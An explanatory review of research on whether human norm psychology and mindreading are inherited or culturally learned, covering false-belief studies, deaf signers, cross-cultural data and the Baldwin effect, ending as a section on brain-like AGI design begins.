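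Children may copy useless steps because they think the steps are part of the proper way to do something. Stefanie Keupp, Tanya Behne and Hannes Rakoczy tested this in 2013 by having a puppet leave out a useless step. Children protested more if an adult had presented the whole sequence as an activity with its own name than as a way to get a result. Familiarity alone can't easily explain the difference, because the children had seen the same actions in both cases. They seem to have treated the step as a rule of the activity, like a rule in a game.

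This can't be the whole explanation, since a child may also suspect that the stick does something she can't see, or want the adult to like her. It also doesn't show that the children inherited a tendency to look for norms, because by the time children are three, adults have often shown them the "right" way to do things that would work just as well another way, such as holding a spoon or saying goodbye. The difference between Aka children and adults suggests that people can become more inclined to copy useless steps as they grow up, perhaps because they learn how often others care how something is done.

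## Whether mindreading depends on language and culture

Mindreading affects how people judge someone who has broken a norm. Suppose a girl is waiting at an ice-cream van and a boy steps in front of her because he thinks she is only looking at the pictures on its side. He has taken her turn, but to see that he didn't push in on purpose, she has to understand that he believes something false.

Mindreading may also help children to think about norms in the first place. On Heyes's account, explicit norm-following begins when a child grasps what other people expect of her. She is reading their minds if she thinks of the expectation as something in their heads, but thinking of it as a rule of the situation is less demanding.

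Heyes counts mindreading, like imitation, as a cognitive gadget. If she is right, children build their explicit thinking about norms partly out of another skill they learn from other people. If mindreading instead matures from an inherited system, humans inherit much of what explicit norm-following requires, even if they inherit nothing specific to norms.

### The false-belief test

Most research on mindreading in children uses the false-belief test. In a typical version, Sally puts a cookie in a drawer and leaves the room, and someone moves the cookie to a desk. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back, and passes by answering "in the drawer". Sally's belief has to be false because otherwise a child could give the right answer just by saying where the cookie is, without thinking about Sally.

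Children in Western countries usually start to pass the test at four or five. Younger children tend to say that Sally will look in the desk, where the cookie really is. They may not understand false beliefs, or they may fail for other reasons, because the test also requires them to follow the story, understand the question and resist naming the cookie's actual place.

### Reading minds and reading print

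*The cultural evolution of mind reading* (Heyes and Frith, 2014) compares mindreading with reading print. Both skills involve finding meaning in signs, such as letters or a frown. Both depend on specialised brain areas, vary between cultures but keep a common core, and can be impaired by heritable disorders. Heyes and Frith propose that babies inherit mechanisms that give them accurate expectations about what people will do. They propose that explicit mindreading, in which a person thinks about someone's beliefs as beliefs, is a separate skill that adults pass on by talking to children.

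The psychologists Alan Leslie and Renée Baillargeon have defended the rival view that humans inherit the concepts needed to understand beliefs. On this view, three-year-olds already have these concepts but can't yet cope with the other demands of the test. Conversation helps them express what they understand, and perhaps use it better.

Strickland and Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, point out that the comparison between mindreading and reading depends on three claims. These are that mindreading varies between cultures as much as reading does, that a specialised brain area need not be inherited, and that what looks like mindreading in babies differs from the skill children learn later. The claim about brain areas is secure, because people who learn to read develop an area specialised for written words. The claim about cultural variation is much weaker. Many societies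 have had no writing, but nobody has found one whose adults can't work out what others want or think.

Mindreading also differs from reading text in that beliefs, unlike letters, can't be seen. *How is mindreading really like reading* (2019), a commentary on Heyes's work, suggests that the similarity lies in the need to make relevant inferences. A reader of a detective story has to decide which details matter, and so does someone wondering why a neighbour didn't say hello. The commentary proposes that culture mainly provides "an apprenticeship in thinking like a mindreader". A child might learn this way by listening to her parents discuss whether the neighbour was angry or just hadn't seen them.

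The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Explaining Human Mind-Reading* notes that a purely nativist account has trouble explaining why mindreading varies between cultures and is so often wrong. A purely cultural account struggles instead to explain why it is so widespread and works as well as it does.

### What babies and toddlers expect

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported evidence that babies understand false beliefs before they can follow a conversation, which would mean that nobody could have taught them by talking. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes the experiment, in which 15-month-olds saw an actor hide a toy, which then moved while she was away. The babies looked longer when she searched in the toy's new place than when she searched where she had left it. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the babies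 expected her to act on her false belief.

There are simpler explanations. A baby might have learned that people look for things where they last saw them, which is a rule about behaviour rather than beliefs. Or she might have linked the actor, the toy and the original place in memory, and looked longer at the new combination. Both explanations require only general-purpose learning.

Some later studies also found that babies respond to false beliefs. *Longer looking to agent with false belief at 7 but not 6* (Hirshkowitz and Rutherford, 2021) found that seven-month-olds distinguished someone with a false belief from someone with a true one. But many attempts to repeat the best-known studies have failed. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and her colleagues reported that 25-month-olds look ahead to the place where a mistaken person will search. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous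 false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports two failed attempts to get this result, with 48 and then 78 children. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including two of the original researchers, tested 160 toddlers with the original videos. Only about half the children looked to the right place even when they didn't need to consider anyone's beliefs, so the method could not show whether they understood false ones.

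ManyBabies, the network that repeated the hill experiment with helpers and hinderers, therefore began with an easier test. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested whether 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults distinguished someone who knows where an object is from someone who doesn't.

In the videos, a bear chases a mouse, which hides in one of two boxes. The bear enters a tunnel with an exit near each box and stays out of sight for four seconds. The researchers measured how long people looked at each exit during this time. In the knowledge condition, the bear had watched the mouse move from one box to the other. In the ignorance condition, the bear had been at the back of the scene and had missed the move. The table shows the share of looking time that went to the exit near the mouse, calculated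 from estimates in the doctoral dissertation of Zimmer, one of the researchers. A viewer with no expectation about which exit the bear would use would score 50 percent.

| Viewers | Bear knew where the mouse was | Bear did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The adults expected the bear to go to the mouse only if it knew where the mouse was. The toddlers expected it to go there whether or not it knew, and more strongly when it didn't, which is the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. In the practice trials, toddlers reliably looked ahead to where the bear was going, so the videos did work in that respect.

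Zimmer and the other researchers consider several explanations. The toddlers may have found it hard to follow both animals at once, and they did look back and forth between bear and mouse less often than adults. They may not have realised that a bear with its back turned couldn't see the mouse. Or they may have expected the mouse to give itself away so that the game could continue, which would be sophisticated mindreading. The researchers have no direct evidence for this last idea, but it illustrates how hard it is to interpret where toddlers look.

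The result removes much of the support for the claim that toddlers have mindreading, especially since telling knowledge from ignorance should be easier than understanding a false belief. It doesn't show that toddlers lack mindreading, however. It weakens the nativist view more than Heyes and Frith's. Heyes and Frith also assumed that babies form accurate expectations about other people, but their view doesn't require babies to understand beliefs.

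### People who learned a language late

Most children learn to talk while they are growing up and spending time with other people, so it is hard to tell which of these helps them understand minds. Some deaf people grow up among hearing relatives who don't sign, and may have years of social life before they learn a language. Researchers can compare them with people who had a language from the start.

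In Nicaragua, deaf children created a new sign language after a centre for special education in Managua brought them together in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Children who arrived later learned a richer version. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested signers twice over two years. The test used few words and, according to Scientific American, included a series of pictures in which a boy puts a toy under a bed and leaves, and another boy moves it.

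Adults who had learned the early version of the language as children used few signs for mental states such as "know" and "think", and failed the test. Signers whose language developed during the two years also got better at understanding false beliefs. Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning a language promotes mature mindreading beyond what social experience provides. Because the same people improved in both language and false-belief understanding, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between groups. But people who learn more signs also have more conversations, so the study can't separate the effect of having words for thoughts from the effect of what others say with them.

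Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with their families through gestures they had invented, known as homesign. The researchers compared them with six signers from the group that created Nicaraguan Sign Language and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

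Each participant saw plates holding one, two and four cookies, chose the plate with four, and then discovered that those four were fakes. The participant then predicted which plate a newcomer would choose, and earned money for a correct answer. The newcomer didn't know about the fakes, so the right answer was the plate with four. In another task, participants discovered that a matchbox held a key, then predicted whether a newcomer would pair the box with something to light or something to unlock.

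| Group | Passed the cookie test | Passed the matchbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First signers of the new language | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing adults with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners could work out what someone across the table saw, so they understood that people can have different views of a scene. Only four homesigners were tested, so the evidence that they were worse at the tests is weak. If homesigners were as likely to pass the cookie test as the hearing adults, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four would fail.

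The hearing adults' results are more surprising. They had spoken Spanish all their lives, and most worked on farms or sold food, yet half failed the cookie test and more than half failed the matchbox test. It is hard to believe that they didn't know people can be mistaken. Gagne and Coppola argue that participants understood the task, because those who failed always chose what they themselves knew to be true. This shows that they weren't guessing, but not that they lacked the concept of a false belief. Schooling may help with this kind of test by giving people practice at answering questions from strangers who already know the answer.

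Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, studied 33 American children aged 4 to 12 who were all fluent signers. Twelve had been exposed to sign language late, starting between three months and seven years of age. On a mindreading test in sign language, these late learners answered 75 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 83 percent for children who had signed from birth. The delay had no detectable effect on the false-belief questions, but late learners did worse on questions about moral judgments, answering 70 percent correctly compared with 91 percent for the others. The moral-judgment result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that conversation may matter most when a child has to combine beliefs with norms.

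The children also watched signed stories in a brain scanner. In adults, an area called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about what people think than to stories about their looks or friendships. Richardson and colleagues measured this as:

selectivity = 100 × (response to thoughts − response to social facts) / (response to thoughts − response to physical events)

A score of 100 means that the area responds no more to friendships than to falling rocks, and a score of 0 means that it responds as much to friendships as to thoughts. Children who had signed from birth averaged 55, and late learners averaged 26. So this area seems to become specialised partly through experience with language, much as another area becomes specialised for print. However, this result included only eight late learners, and their scores did not predict how well they did on the mindreading tests.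 Adults who had learned to sign late showed no such difference, so a short delay may not have lasting effects.

If delayed language only hides a mindreading ability that deaf children already have, they should do better on tests with few words. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning over time* describes studies in which deaf children with delayed language were also late to pass tests that required hardly any language. The best predictors of success were vocabulary and understanding sentences like "Sally thinks that the cookie is in the drawer". Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024), in *False belief understanding in deaf children*, even found that children with cochlear implants, devices that give deaf people some hearing, did better than chance on a spoken test but not on two tests without words. A story in words may help a child keep track of who knows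 what. However, the review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of deaf young adults in which the age at which they learned to sign did not predict their mindreading.

Families also seem to matter for hearing children. In 2005, Claire Hughes and her colleagues gave mindreading tasks to 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins. Identical twins' scores were about as similar as those of non-identical twins, with correlations of roughly 0.5 for both. This suggests that genes explained little of the difference between children, and that the homes and neighbourhoods twins shared explained much more. Children with better language and from better-off families tended to score higher. An earlier study of 119 pairs of three-year-olds, by Hughes and Alexandra Cutting, had found a large genetic effect, but the later sample was much bigger. Like other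 twin studies, neither can show how children come to understand beliefs in the first place.

### When children pass in different societies

If mindreading matures on an inherited schedule, children everywhere should pass the false-belief test at roughly the same age. In 2005, Tara Callaghan and her colleagues gave the same test to children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand. Children in all five countries began to pass at about age five.

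Later studies found more variation. In 2008, David Liu and his colleagues combined results from more than 3,000 Chinese children with results from North American children. Children in both groups improved in much the same way, but the age at which they typically passed differed by two years or more between places. Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble then tested more than 300 children in Samoa, more than Callaghan's team had tested in all five countries. Most did not pass until about eight, and roughly a third of the oldest children still failed. Heyes reports that Dixson and colleagues (2018) found that 38 percent of children aged 12 to 14 on the island of Nguna in Vanuatu failed a test that American children usually pass at four or five.

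Children in different cultures also come to understand mental states in different orders. In 2011, Ameneh Shahaeian and her colleagues compared children aged three to six in Iran and Australia. Australian children tended to understand that people can have different opinions before they understood that someone who hasn't looked in a box doesn't know what is inside. Iranian children tended to learn the two in the opposite order, as Chinese children had in earlier research. The two groups did about equally well overall. One explanation is that Australian parents encourage children to express opinions, while Iranian parents put more emphasis on knowledge and respect for elders.

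This difference in order is better evidence for learning than a difference in age is. A general delay could have many causes, including poor health or unfamiliarity with tests, but these would not make children better at one task and worse at another. The difference in order still doesn't show that children learn the concepts themselves, because children who inherited the concepts of opinion and knowledge might get more practice with one than the other.

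### What a late pass means

If a twelve-year-old in Vanuatu fails the false-belief test, there are three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. She may not understand false beliefs. She may understand them but not show it, perhaps because people around her think it rude to talk about what someone is thinking. Or the test may not suit her, because she finds it strange that an adult would ask a question they already know the answer to.

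| Why a child might fail | What researchers should find if this is right |
|---|---|
| She doesn't understand false beliefs | She also fails when a familiar adult tests her in a familiar way, and in daily life she doesn't try to fool people or warn those who are mistaken |
| She understands them but doesn't express it | She does badly when asked what someone thinks, but well when she can show her understanding by acting, or when people encourage her to talk about thoughts |
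| The test doesn't suit her | She does much better when researchers change the setting or the way they ask, and many competent local adults fail the original test too |

The hearing adults in Nicaragua are a strong reason to take the last explanation seriously. That explanation would also help account for the very different results two teams got in Samoa. Only the first explanation would directly support Heyes's claim that children have to learn explicit mindreading. The second would show that culture affects how people use mindreading, which matters for norms but is compatible with an inherited system.

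Children's explanations of their answers are also ambiguous. According to Heyes, Japanese children are more likely than European and North American children to explain their predictions by a rule or the situation, and less likely to mention what the person thinks. She suggests that explicit norm-following depends more on rules in societies like Japan. For example, a Japanese person might help because of a definite rule about helping, while a European might help because of a vague belief that others expect it. This is possible, but a child who justifies her answer by a rule may still have reached it by considering what the person thinks.

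### Societies that avoid talking about minds

Anthropologists have reported that people in many Pacific societies say nobody can know what is in another person's head or heart, an idea known as the opacity of other minds. In Samoa, for example, adults may decline to guess why someone did something. People in these societies may still infer what others are thinking, even if they don't talk about it. But their children would hear less talk about thoughts, and might learn to put more weight on what people do.

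In 2016, Clark Barrett and his colleagues tested whether people's intentions matter equally to moral judgment everywhere. They told adults in Los Angeles, rural Ukraine and eight small-scale societies about offences that someone committed either on purpose or by accident. In one story, a man took another person's bag, either deliberately or because he thought it was his own. People in every society took intentions or other excuses into account to some extent, but the extent varied greatly. Whether the man had made a mistake mattered a lot in Los Angeles but made little difference on Yasawa, an island in Fiji where people tend to avoid discussing others' thoughts.

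These results seem to conflict with Amir and colleagues' finding that people in five societies agreed that one should forgive accidental mistakes. But people can forgive a man who took the wrong bag and still think he did something bad. The offences also differed, and someone who loses a bag is worse off whatever the taker intended.

Barrett's results show that societies have different norms about when intentions excuse an offence. They leave open whether people on Yasawa are less able to think about intentions or just consider them less relevant. In 2019, Rita McNamara and her colleagues found that people there judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm, but reversed this judgment after the researchers prompted them to think about thoughts. The participants could hardly have learned to read minds from a short prompt, so they could already do it, and their culture had taught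 them when to leave it out of a moral judgment.

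## What must be inherited for the rest to be learned

A dog that grows up alongside a toddler hears the same scoldings and much of the same talk about taking turns. The dog may learn not to steal from the table, but it will never object that another dog has gone out of turn. So even if children learn to think about norms from other people, they must inherit something that makes this learning possible. Heyes calls this inheritance the genetic starter kit and thinks it consists mostly of stronger versions of abilities other animals also have.

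Reading may draw on more inherited ability than people expect. In a commentary on Heyes's book, Andrew Whiten, who studies social learning in apes and children, points out that hunters can read from tracks that a kudu with a lame calf went north an hour ago. Humans have hunted for a very long time, so genes that made people better at interpreting tracks may now help them interpret print, though those genes would not amount to a reading instinct.

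### The starter kit

Heyes thinks humans evolved to tolerate and enjoy each other's company more. Tolerance lets a child stay close while adults eat, work and quarrel, so she can see what they approve of. Because she enjoys their company, their smiles and scoldings affect her more.

A difference in how much learners enjoy a smile could reverse what they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smile is worth 1 to a child and 0.2 to a young chimpanzee, and that grabbing fruit is worth 0.5 to both. If each wait earns a smile, ordinary reinforcement learning will raise the value of waiting towards 1 for the child and 0.2 for the chimpanzee. The child ends up waiting and the chimpanzee grabbing, although both learned in the same way.

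Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020), in *Sinking In*, cite evidence that people are more likely than chimpanzees to choose social activities over other activities. This difference need not be entirely genetic, because the people had grown up in human families. Chimpanzees raised by humans imitate better than other chimpanzees, so upbringing might affect their preference for social activities too.

The evidence for inheritance is better for babies' attention to faces than for their interest in voices, because newborns have had hardly any chance to learn about faces but could already hear voices in the womb. In a 2019 study that Heyes discusses, newborns' brains responded more strongly to upright face-like patterns than to upside-down ones. The neuroscientists Iannetti and Vallortigara objected that this response fades within days, so it can't be the beginning of an adult's skill with faces. Heyes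 replies that the bias could still start that skill by drawing the baby's attention to faces for long enough that general learning can take over. A baby who looks at faces also sees who smiles at what, which is useful for learning norms.

Like humans, many other species attend more to the movement of living things than to other movement, according to Heyes and colleagues, though human babies are especially attentive to faces and moving hands.

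The rest of the kit consists of general abilities, such as learning by association, memory and self-control. A child with a good memory can connect a scolding with something she did a minute ago, and a child with self-control can follow a rule against taking sweets even when she wants them. Heyes originally put self-control, working memory and the ability to switch between tasks in the kit because they are partly heritable, are found in other animals and seem to be stronger in humans.

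The psychologists Senne Braem and Bernhard Hommel argue that people may learn these abilities too. People tend to repeat a task when they could switch to another, but this tendency shrinks or disappears if experimenters reward switching. If training in one task strengthened a general power of control, it should improve performance in others, but it rarely does. Humans also aren't always better than other primates. In studies using a computer task without words, baboons, children and seminomadic adults from northern Namibia were all better than North American adults at dropping a familiar strategy for a more efficient one. Control depends on dopamine, and genes affect how well the brain's dopamine pathways work, so Braem and Hommel suggest that people may inherit what supports these abilities rather than the abilities themselves.

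Heyes now finds this plausible, but wonders how wild animals would get enough of the right social experience to develop such control. If Braem and Hommel are right, the inherited kit is even smaller than she first thought.

Heyes calls changes like these "Small Ordinary" because they adjust how strongly an existing process works, or what information reaches it, rather than adding a "Big Special" mechanism for norms. Their effects need not be small. The child and the chimpanzee with the fruit differ in one number, yet an observer might well conclude that only the child had a mechanism for norms.

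Paul Badcock and his colleagues object that this picture limits inheritance too much to early biases. Hormones, moods and the timing of puberty also have a strong biological basis and affect social behaviour throughout life. For instance, a teenager's sudden fear of looking different from her friends might be partly due to genes that had little effect on her at four. Such changes could still be Small Ordinary ones, but researchers who studied only babies would miss them.

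### Richer kits

Schmidt and colleagues propose that humans inherit a capacity for shared activities, called shared intentionality, which would add a lot to what children start with. On this view, two children building a tower together not only predict each other's moves but also understand that they are building it jointly, and each will call the other back if she wanders off. Children later come to see their group's customs as things that "we" do. According to the theory, other animals lack this capacity altogether, rather than having a weaker form of it. People also use it to talk, teach and play.

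Tomasello, the best-known advocate of shared intentionality, has made a claim that sounds closer to Sripada and Stich's. In *Children's developing understanding of social norms* (2025), he writes that children in all cultures seem to be born with "the same basic norm psychology". But he also says that they begin to understand norms as norms only between the ages of three and five, when they start to enforce norms on others and to say what people "must" or "ought to" do. By five, they can invent rules for a game and treat them as binding on everyone who plays, which suggests to Tomasello that they see agreement, and not only adult authority, as a source of obligation.

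This timetable fits learning as well as it fits an inherited ability that matures late. By five, a child has played many games in which players agreed on a rule and then complained when somebody broke it. Tomasello's claim also depends on what he means by "basic". If he means the capacity for shared activity, his claim is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' view that children inherit nothing specific to norms. If he means processes dedicated to norms, he needs evidence that general learning and shared activity could not produce them.

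Heyes wants shared intentionality tested against rival theories. She objects that Schmidt and colleagues' controls for familiarity were rarely part of a comparison in which a named rival predicted a different result. Her objection is a little too strong, because an experiment that rules out familiarity as an explanation counts against a theory based on familiarity, even if it wasn't designed to test that theory. But it doesn't count against a theory based on reward, and Heyes's theory includes both familiarity and reward.

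Heyes also thinks her theory would be easier to test against an inherited norm system than either would be to test against shared intentionality, because the first two both describe the mind as processing information. But the three theories' predictions about behaviour could still be compared. Suppose some toddlers play a game with a partner, while others watch strangers play it and see them frown at mistakes. If protest depends on a sense of "we", toddlers should protest mainly at their own partner's mistakes. If it depends on detecting norms, the toddlers who only watched should protest too, because they saw the frowns. Experimenters would have to make the game equally familiar and rewarding for both groups, so that Heyes's theory predicted no difference between them.

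Birch thinks humans inherit an implicit norm skill that began with toolmaking. Someone learning to strike flakes from a stone has to develop a feel for whether a blow is right, often before she can explain her mistakes. Birch thinks this feel later grew, through teaching, into a sense of how to behave towards other people. Heyes doesn't think people inherit the part specific to norms, but she likes the core of the idea: "Doing right by your neighbor resembles getting it right with your hands." She suggests that children might build their explicit thinking about norms partly from practical skill, as well as from reasoning and mindreading.

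A sense of correct performance could explain why a norm violation feels wrong to the person who commits it, but not why strangers object. A potter who makes a lopsided bowl for herself has made a mistake, but she hasn't wronged anyone, and no one need be angry with her. Studies of brain injuries could test Birch's hypothesis. If people use the same inherited mechanisms for crafts and conduct, injuries that damage skilled handwork should often also damage people's feel for how to behave.

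### Why a useful skill might become an instinct

A powerful objection to Heyes's small inherited kit is that natural selection should have made it bigger. Heyes and colleagues explain why with a story about squirrels. Invaders drive the squirrels into a place where the only food is a new kind of nut, which they can open only by a complicated sequence of biting and hammering. A few squirrels learn the sequence by trial and error. Any mutation that makes the sequence easier to learn now helps a squirrel survive, so such mutations spread and build up. After many generations, young squirrels may open the nuts with little or no practice.

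This process is called genetic assimilation, or the Baldwin effect. Learning keeps the squirrels alive, which gives selection time to favour genes that make the learning quicker. The learned habits themselves don't alter any genes. The same could have happened with norms. If children who needed fewer scoldings to understand rules were more likely to survive, their descendants might eventually have needed hardly any.

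Heyes had argued that twin studies gave no sign that imitation or mindreading had become instincts. The evolutionary psychologist Marco Del Giudice disputed this in *Cognitive gadgets* (2019), a commentary on her book of the same name. He pointed out that she had misreported McEwen's study of imitation, which did find a genetic effect, and had omitted another study, which put the heritability of imitation at age two at 45 percent. Heyes admitted the mistake but replied that her case for imitation rests on experiments, not twin studies.

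Heritability doesn't show whether an ability is innate, as Del Giudice argued. Interest and skill in chess, for example, are about 40 to 50 percent heritable, but nobody thinks humans evolved to play chess. Heyes accepts that twin studies are of limited use here.

His more important criticism is that Heyes leaves out the possibilities between an instinct and a gadget. Newborns prefer sweet tastes to bitter ones, for example, but people spend years learning which foods to like, and pregnancy can overturn preferences held since childhood. Norm psychology might develop in a similar way, from an inborn starting point that guides later learning without determining the outcome.

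Heyes replies that instincts and gadgets are the two ends of a continuum, and that she would happily place an ability in the middle if the evidence supported it. But she rejects assuming, whenever the evidence is unclear, that genes, individual experience and culture contribute about equally. She compares the problem to baking a cake. A baker has to vary flour and oven temperature separately to find out how each affects the result. In *Testing cognitive gadgets* (2019), she similarly warns that being ready to accept any mixture of genetic and environmental change would leave research unconstrained by evidence.

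This demand is reasonable, but it applies to her own position too. A lack of evidence that norm psychology became partly innate is not evidence that it stayed learned, and it is hard to see how anyone could recover the intermediate stages. Heyes and colleagues acknowledge that the Baldwin effect has few well-established examples in any species.

### Whether there was time

This objection does not apply to reading because writing is only five or six thousand years old. That is at most about 240 human generations, and for most of that time few people could read. In the simplest model of selection, a gene that raises the number of surviving offspring by 1 percent takes about 920 generations, or roughly 23,000 years, to spread from 1 percent of a population to 99 percent.

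Norms are probably much older. Heyes reports that the philosopher Ross Pain estimates the norm gadget first appeared during the Acheulean, a toolmaking tradition that lasted from about 1.7 million to 300,000 years ago. Pain attributes it to *Homo heidelbergensis* and perhaps to later forms of *Homo erectus*. Early Acheulean toolmakers shaped stone only with other stones, but later ones also used hammers of antler, bone or wood to make thinner tools. The argument is that a beginner could hardly have learned the later methods unless someone told her what she was doing right and wrong.

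Heyes points out that the argument depends on large assumptions about the kinds of thinking needed to make a stone tool. A beginner might learn a great deal by watching and breaking stones. Even if toolmakers corrected their pupils, they may have had standards for tools long before they had rules about sharing or marriage.

Heyes also asks whether an Acheulean date for norms would make a gadget more likely than an instinct. It would not, and it would rule out the defence that selection has had too little time to produce an instinct. Even 300,000 years is about 12,000 generations, more than ten times as long as the gene in the example needs to spread, and Heyes accepts that norms have probably mattered for long enough. Reading, the best-known gadget, is therefore a less reassuring comparison than it first seems, because selection has had no time to assimilate it.

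### When hard-wiring pays

Heyes's better defence is that genes with the potential to replace learning may have brought little or no advantage. A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows what this depends on. Suppose that a child born with some part of norm psychology already in place has 1 percent higher fitness than one who has to learn it, because she avoids the mistakes of learning. But if the group's practices change so that they no longer fit what she was born with, her fitness is 5 percent lower. If practices fit in a share p of generations, then:

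average advantage = p × 1% − (1 − p) × 5%

This is positive only when p is more than five-sixths, or about 83 percent. In general, p must exceed the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the saving. If children can learn the same thing easily and reliably from the people around them, so that hard-wiring saves only 0.1 percent, practices must stay stable in more than 98 percent of generations. But if the inborn part is a mild bias that experience can override, the loss when it is wrong might be only 0.5 percent. A bias that saves 1 percent is then beneficial on average as long as practices fit it in more than a third of generations. Selection should therefore favour mild biases much more readily than rigid instincts.

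Nick Chater, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen used a computer simulation to study a similar problem for language in *Restrictions on biological adaptation in language evolution* (2009). Their simulated learners had to acquire a set of features, each with two possible values, much as a language may put the verb before or after its object. Some genes made one value easier to learn, while neutral genes let a learner acquire either value, but more slowly. Fitness depended only on how fast the learners learned.

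When the language stayed the same for 500 generations, the neutral genes died out and learners were soon born expecting the right values. When the language changed at least as fast as genes could, the neutral genes prevailed, because a bias towards an earlier version of the language was worse than no bias. Real languages change quickly. Heyes and colleagues note that Hindi, Danish and Welsh all descend from a language spoken within the last 10,000 years. Chater, Reali and Christiansen conclude that languages evolved to fit the human brain, rather than the reverse.

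Much the same is true of the content of norms. Rules about food, dress and marriage vary greatly and can change within a lifetime, so a child born expecting a particular rule would often be wrong. Rules also adapt to the minds that learn them, as when rules of etiquette survive because disgust makes them memorable. But Sripada and Stich call the mechanism innate, not the content, so the argument works against them only if the mechanism's task also keeps changing.

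Part of the problem of learning norms is probably the same in every society. People in every known society react badly to some kinds of behaviour, and newcomers do better if they can quickly find out which kinds. Heyes and colleagues themselves say that speech is a better candidate for the Baldwin effect than grammar, because speakers of every language face the same problem of controlling their lips, tongue and breath. Detecting disapproval looks more like speech than grammar in this respect.

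One answer to a similar point about universal features of grammar is that the Baldwin effect was supposed to explain why those features are universal, so an explanation based on it can't take their universality for granted. This answer is much less effective for norms. People who live together have reasons to resent theft and desertion even without an inherited norm system, so disapproval of these acts could have been universal before any genes adapted to it. The argument from change is therefore good evidence against inborn rules, but not against an inborn readiness to look for rules.

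### What selection changed in flies and rats

Since nobody can watch human ancestors evolve, Heyes and colleagues look at simpler kinds of learning, beginning with fruit flies, which breed fast enough for researchers to observe the Baldwin effect directly. In one experiment, female flies could lay eggs on an orange-flavoured or a pineapple-flavoured surface, one of which contained bitter quinine. The researchers then offered both flavours without quinine and bred only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not contained it before, so flies that remembered which flavour to avoid had more descendants. After 45 generations, the flies learned more quickly to avoid flavours paired with quinine, including tomato and apple, which were new to them.

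This doesn't show which part of the flies had changed. They might have evolved a better way of linking flavours with quinine, which would be a change to a central process, one that draws inferences and stores them. Or they might simply have become better at tasting quinine, a change to a peripheral process. Heyes and colleagues compare peripheral processes to scanners and printers because these supply information to the central processes or turn the results into behaviour.

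For a long time, psychologists thought they had good evidence of specialised central processes in rats and people. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling reported that rats readily learned to avoid a flavour that came before illness, or a light and noise that came before an electric shock, but not when the pairings were swapped. Martin Seligman then proposed that humans are "prepared" to learn fears of things that threatened their ancestors, such as snakes. Later experiments contradicted most of his theory's predictions.

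| Early claim | What later research found |
|---|---|
| Rats don't learn to link flavours with shock | They do if there is a longer gap between the flavour and the shock |
| Rats don't learn to link other signals with illness | They do, and it shows when researchers measure freezing and avoidance as well as drinking |
| People learn to fear snakes faster than flowers | Researchers have rarely found this |
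| A learned fear of snakes fades more slowly | Most studies found no difference, and most of the positive results came from one laboratory |
| Telling people that no more shocks will come doesn't reduce their fear of snakes | Instructions change fear of snakes as they change other learned fears |

Snakes do seem to be special in attracting attention. Babies aged six to nine months show a larger drop in heart rate when watching snakes than when watching elephants, a sign of interest rather than fear. Peter Lovibond and his colleagues separated attention from learning by teaching people which pictures came with shocks, one picture at a time, and then showing the pictures in pairs. People reacted more strongly to a pair that included something like a snake, whether the shocks had come with the snake or with the harmless picture beside it. A special mechanism for learning to fear snakes should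 have strengthened the reaction only when the snake had come with shocks.

Heyes concludes that selection improves such learning by changing its inputs and outputs, without changing its central processes. She argues that because a norm gadget would be a central process, this research gives no reason to expect that the gadget became an instinct.

The conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. Heyes and colleagues acknowledge that the rat studies do not prove that central processes never change, and they list normative thinking among the abilities that the Baldwin effect might have shaped. Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020) argue in *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity* that the result depends on how the trait already responds to experience. Learning to avoid a taste may therefore be a poor guide to learning what other people expect. The flies still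 had to learn after 45 generations of selection, so showing that training can change an ability doesn't rule out genetic adaptation for that ability.

Changes to outputs could also make Sripada and Stich partly right. Rats make disgusted faces at a flavour they have learned predicts nausea, but freeze if they have learned that it predicts pain. The learning seems to be the same, but the responses are specialised. Humans might similarly learn norms with general processes but inherit special responses to violations, such as shame at their own and anger at other people's. They would then inherit part of a mechanism for executing norms, but no mechanism for acquiring them.

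The method that Heyes and colleagues recommend for flies, which combines two kinds of signal with two kinds of outcome, would also work with children. One group of toddlers could learn which of a person's actions leads to a frown, and a second group which action leads to a loud noise. A third group could learn which of two lights leads to a frown, and a fourth which light leads to the noise. If humans inherit a central mechanism for norms, toddlers should learn unusually quickly only when actions are paired with frowns. If they only pay more attention to people, they should learn faster whenever an action or a frown is involved. But toddlers have already seen many frowns follow actions, so researchers would also have to test babies who have seen few.

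## What a brain-like AGI would need built in

The designers of a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AI modelled on the human brain, would have to decide which parts of norm psychology to write into its code and which to let it learn from experience. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has worked since 2019 on the closely related problem of how the brain produces social instincts.

### Two subsystems

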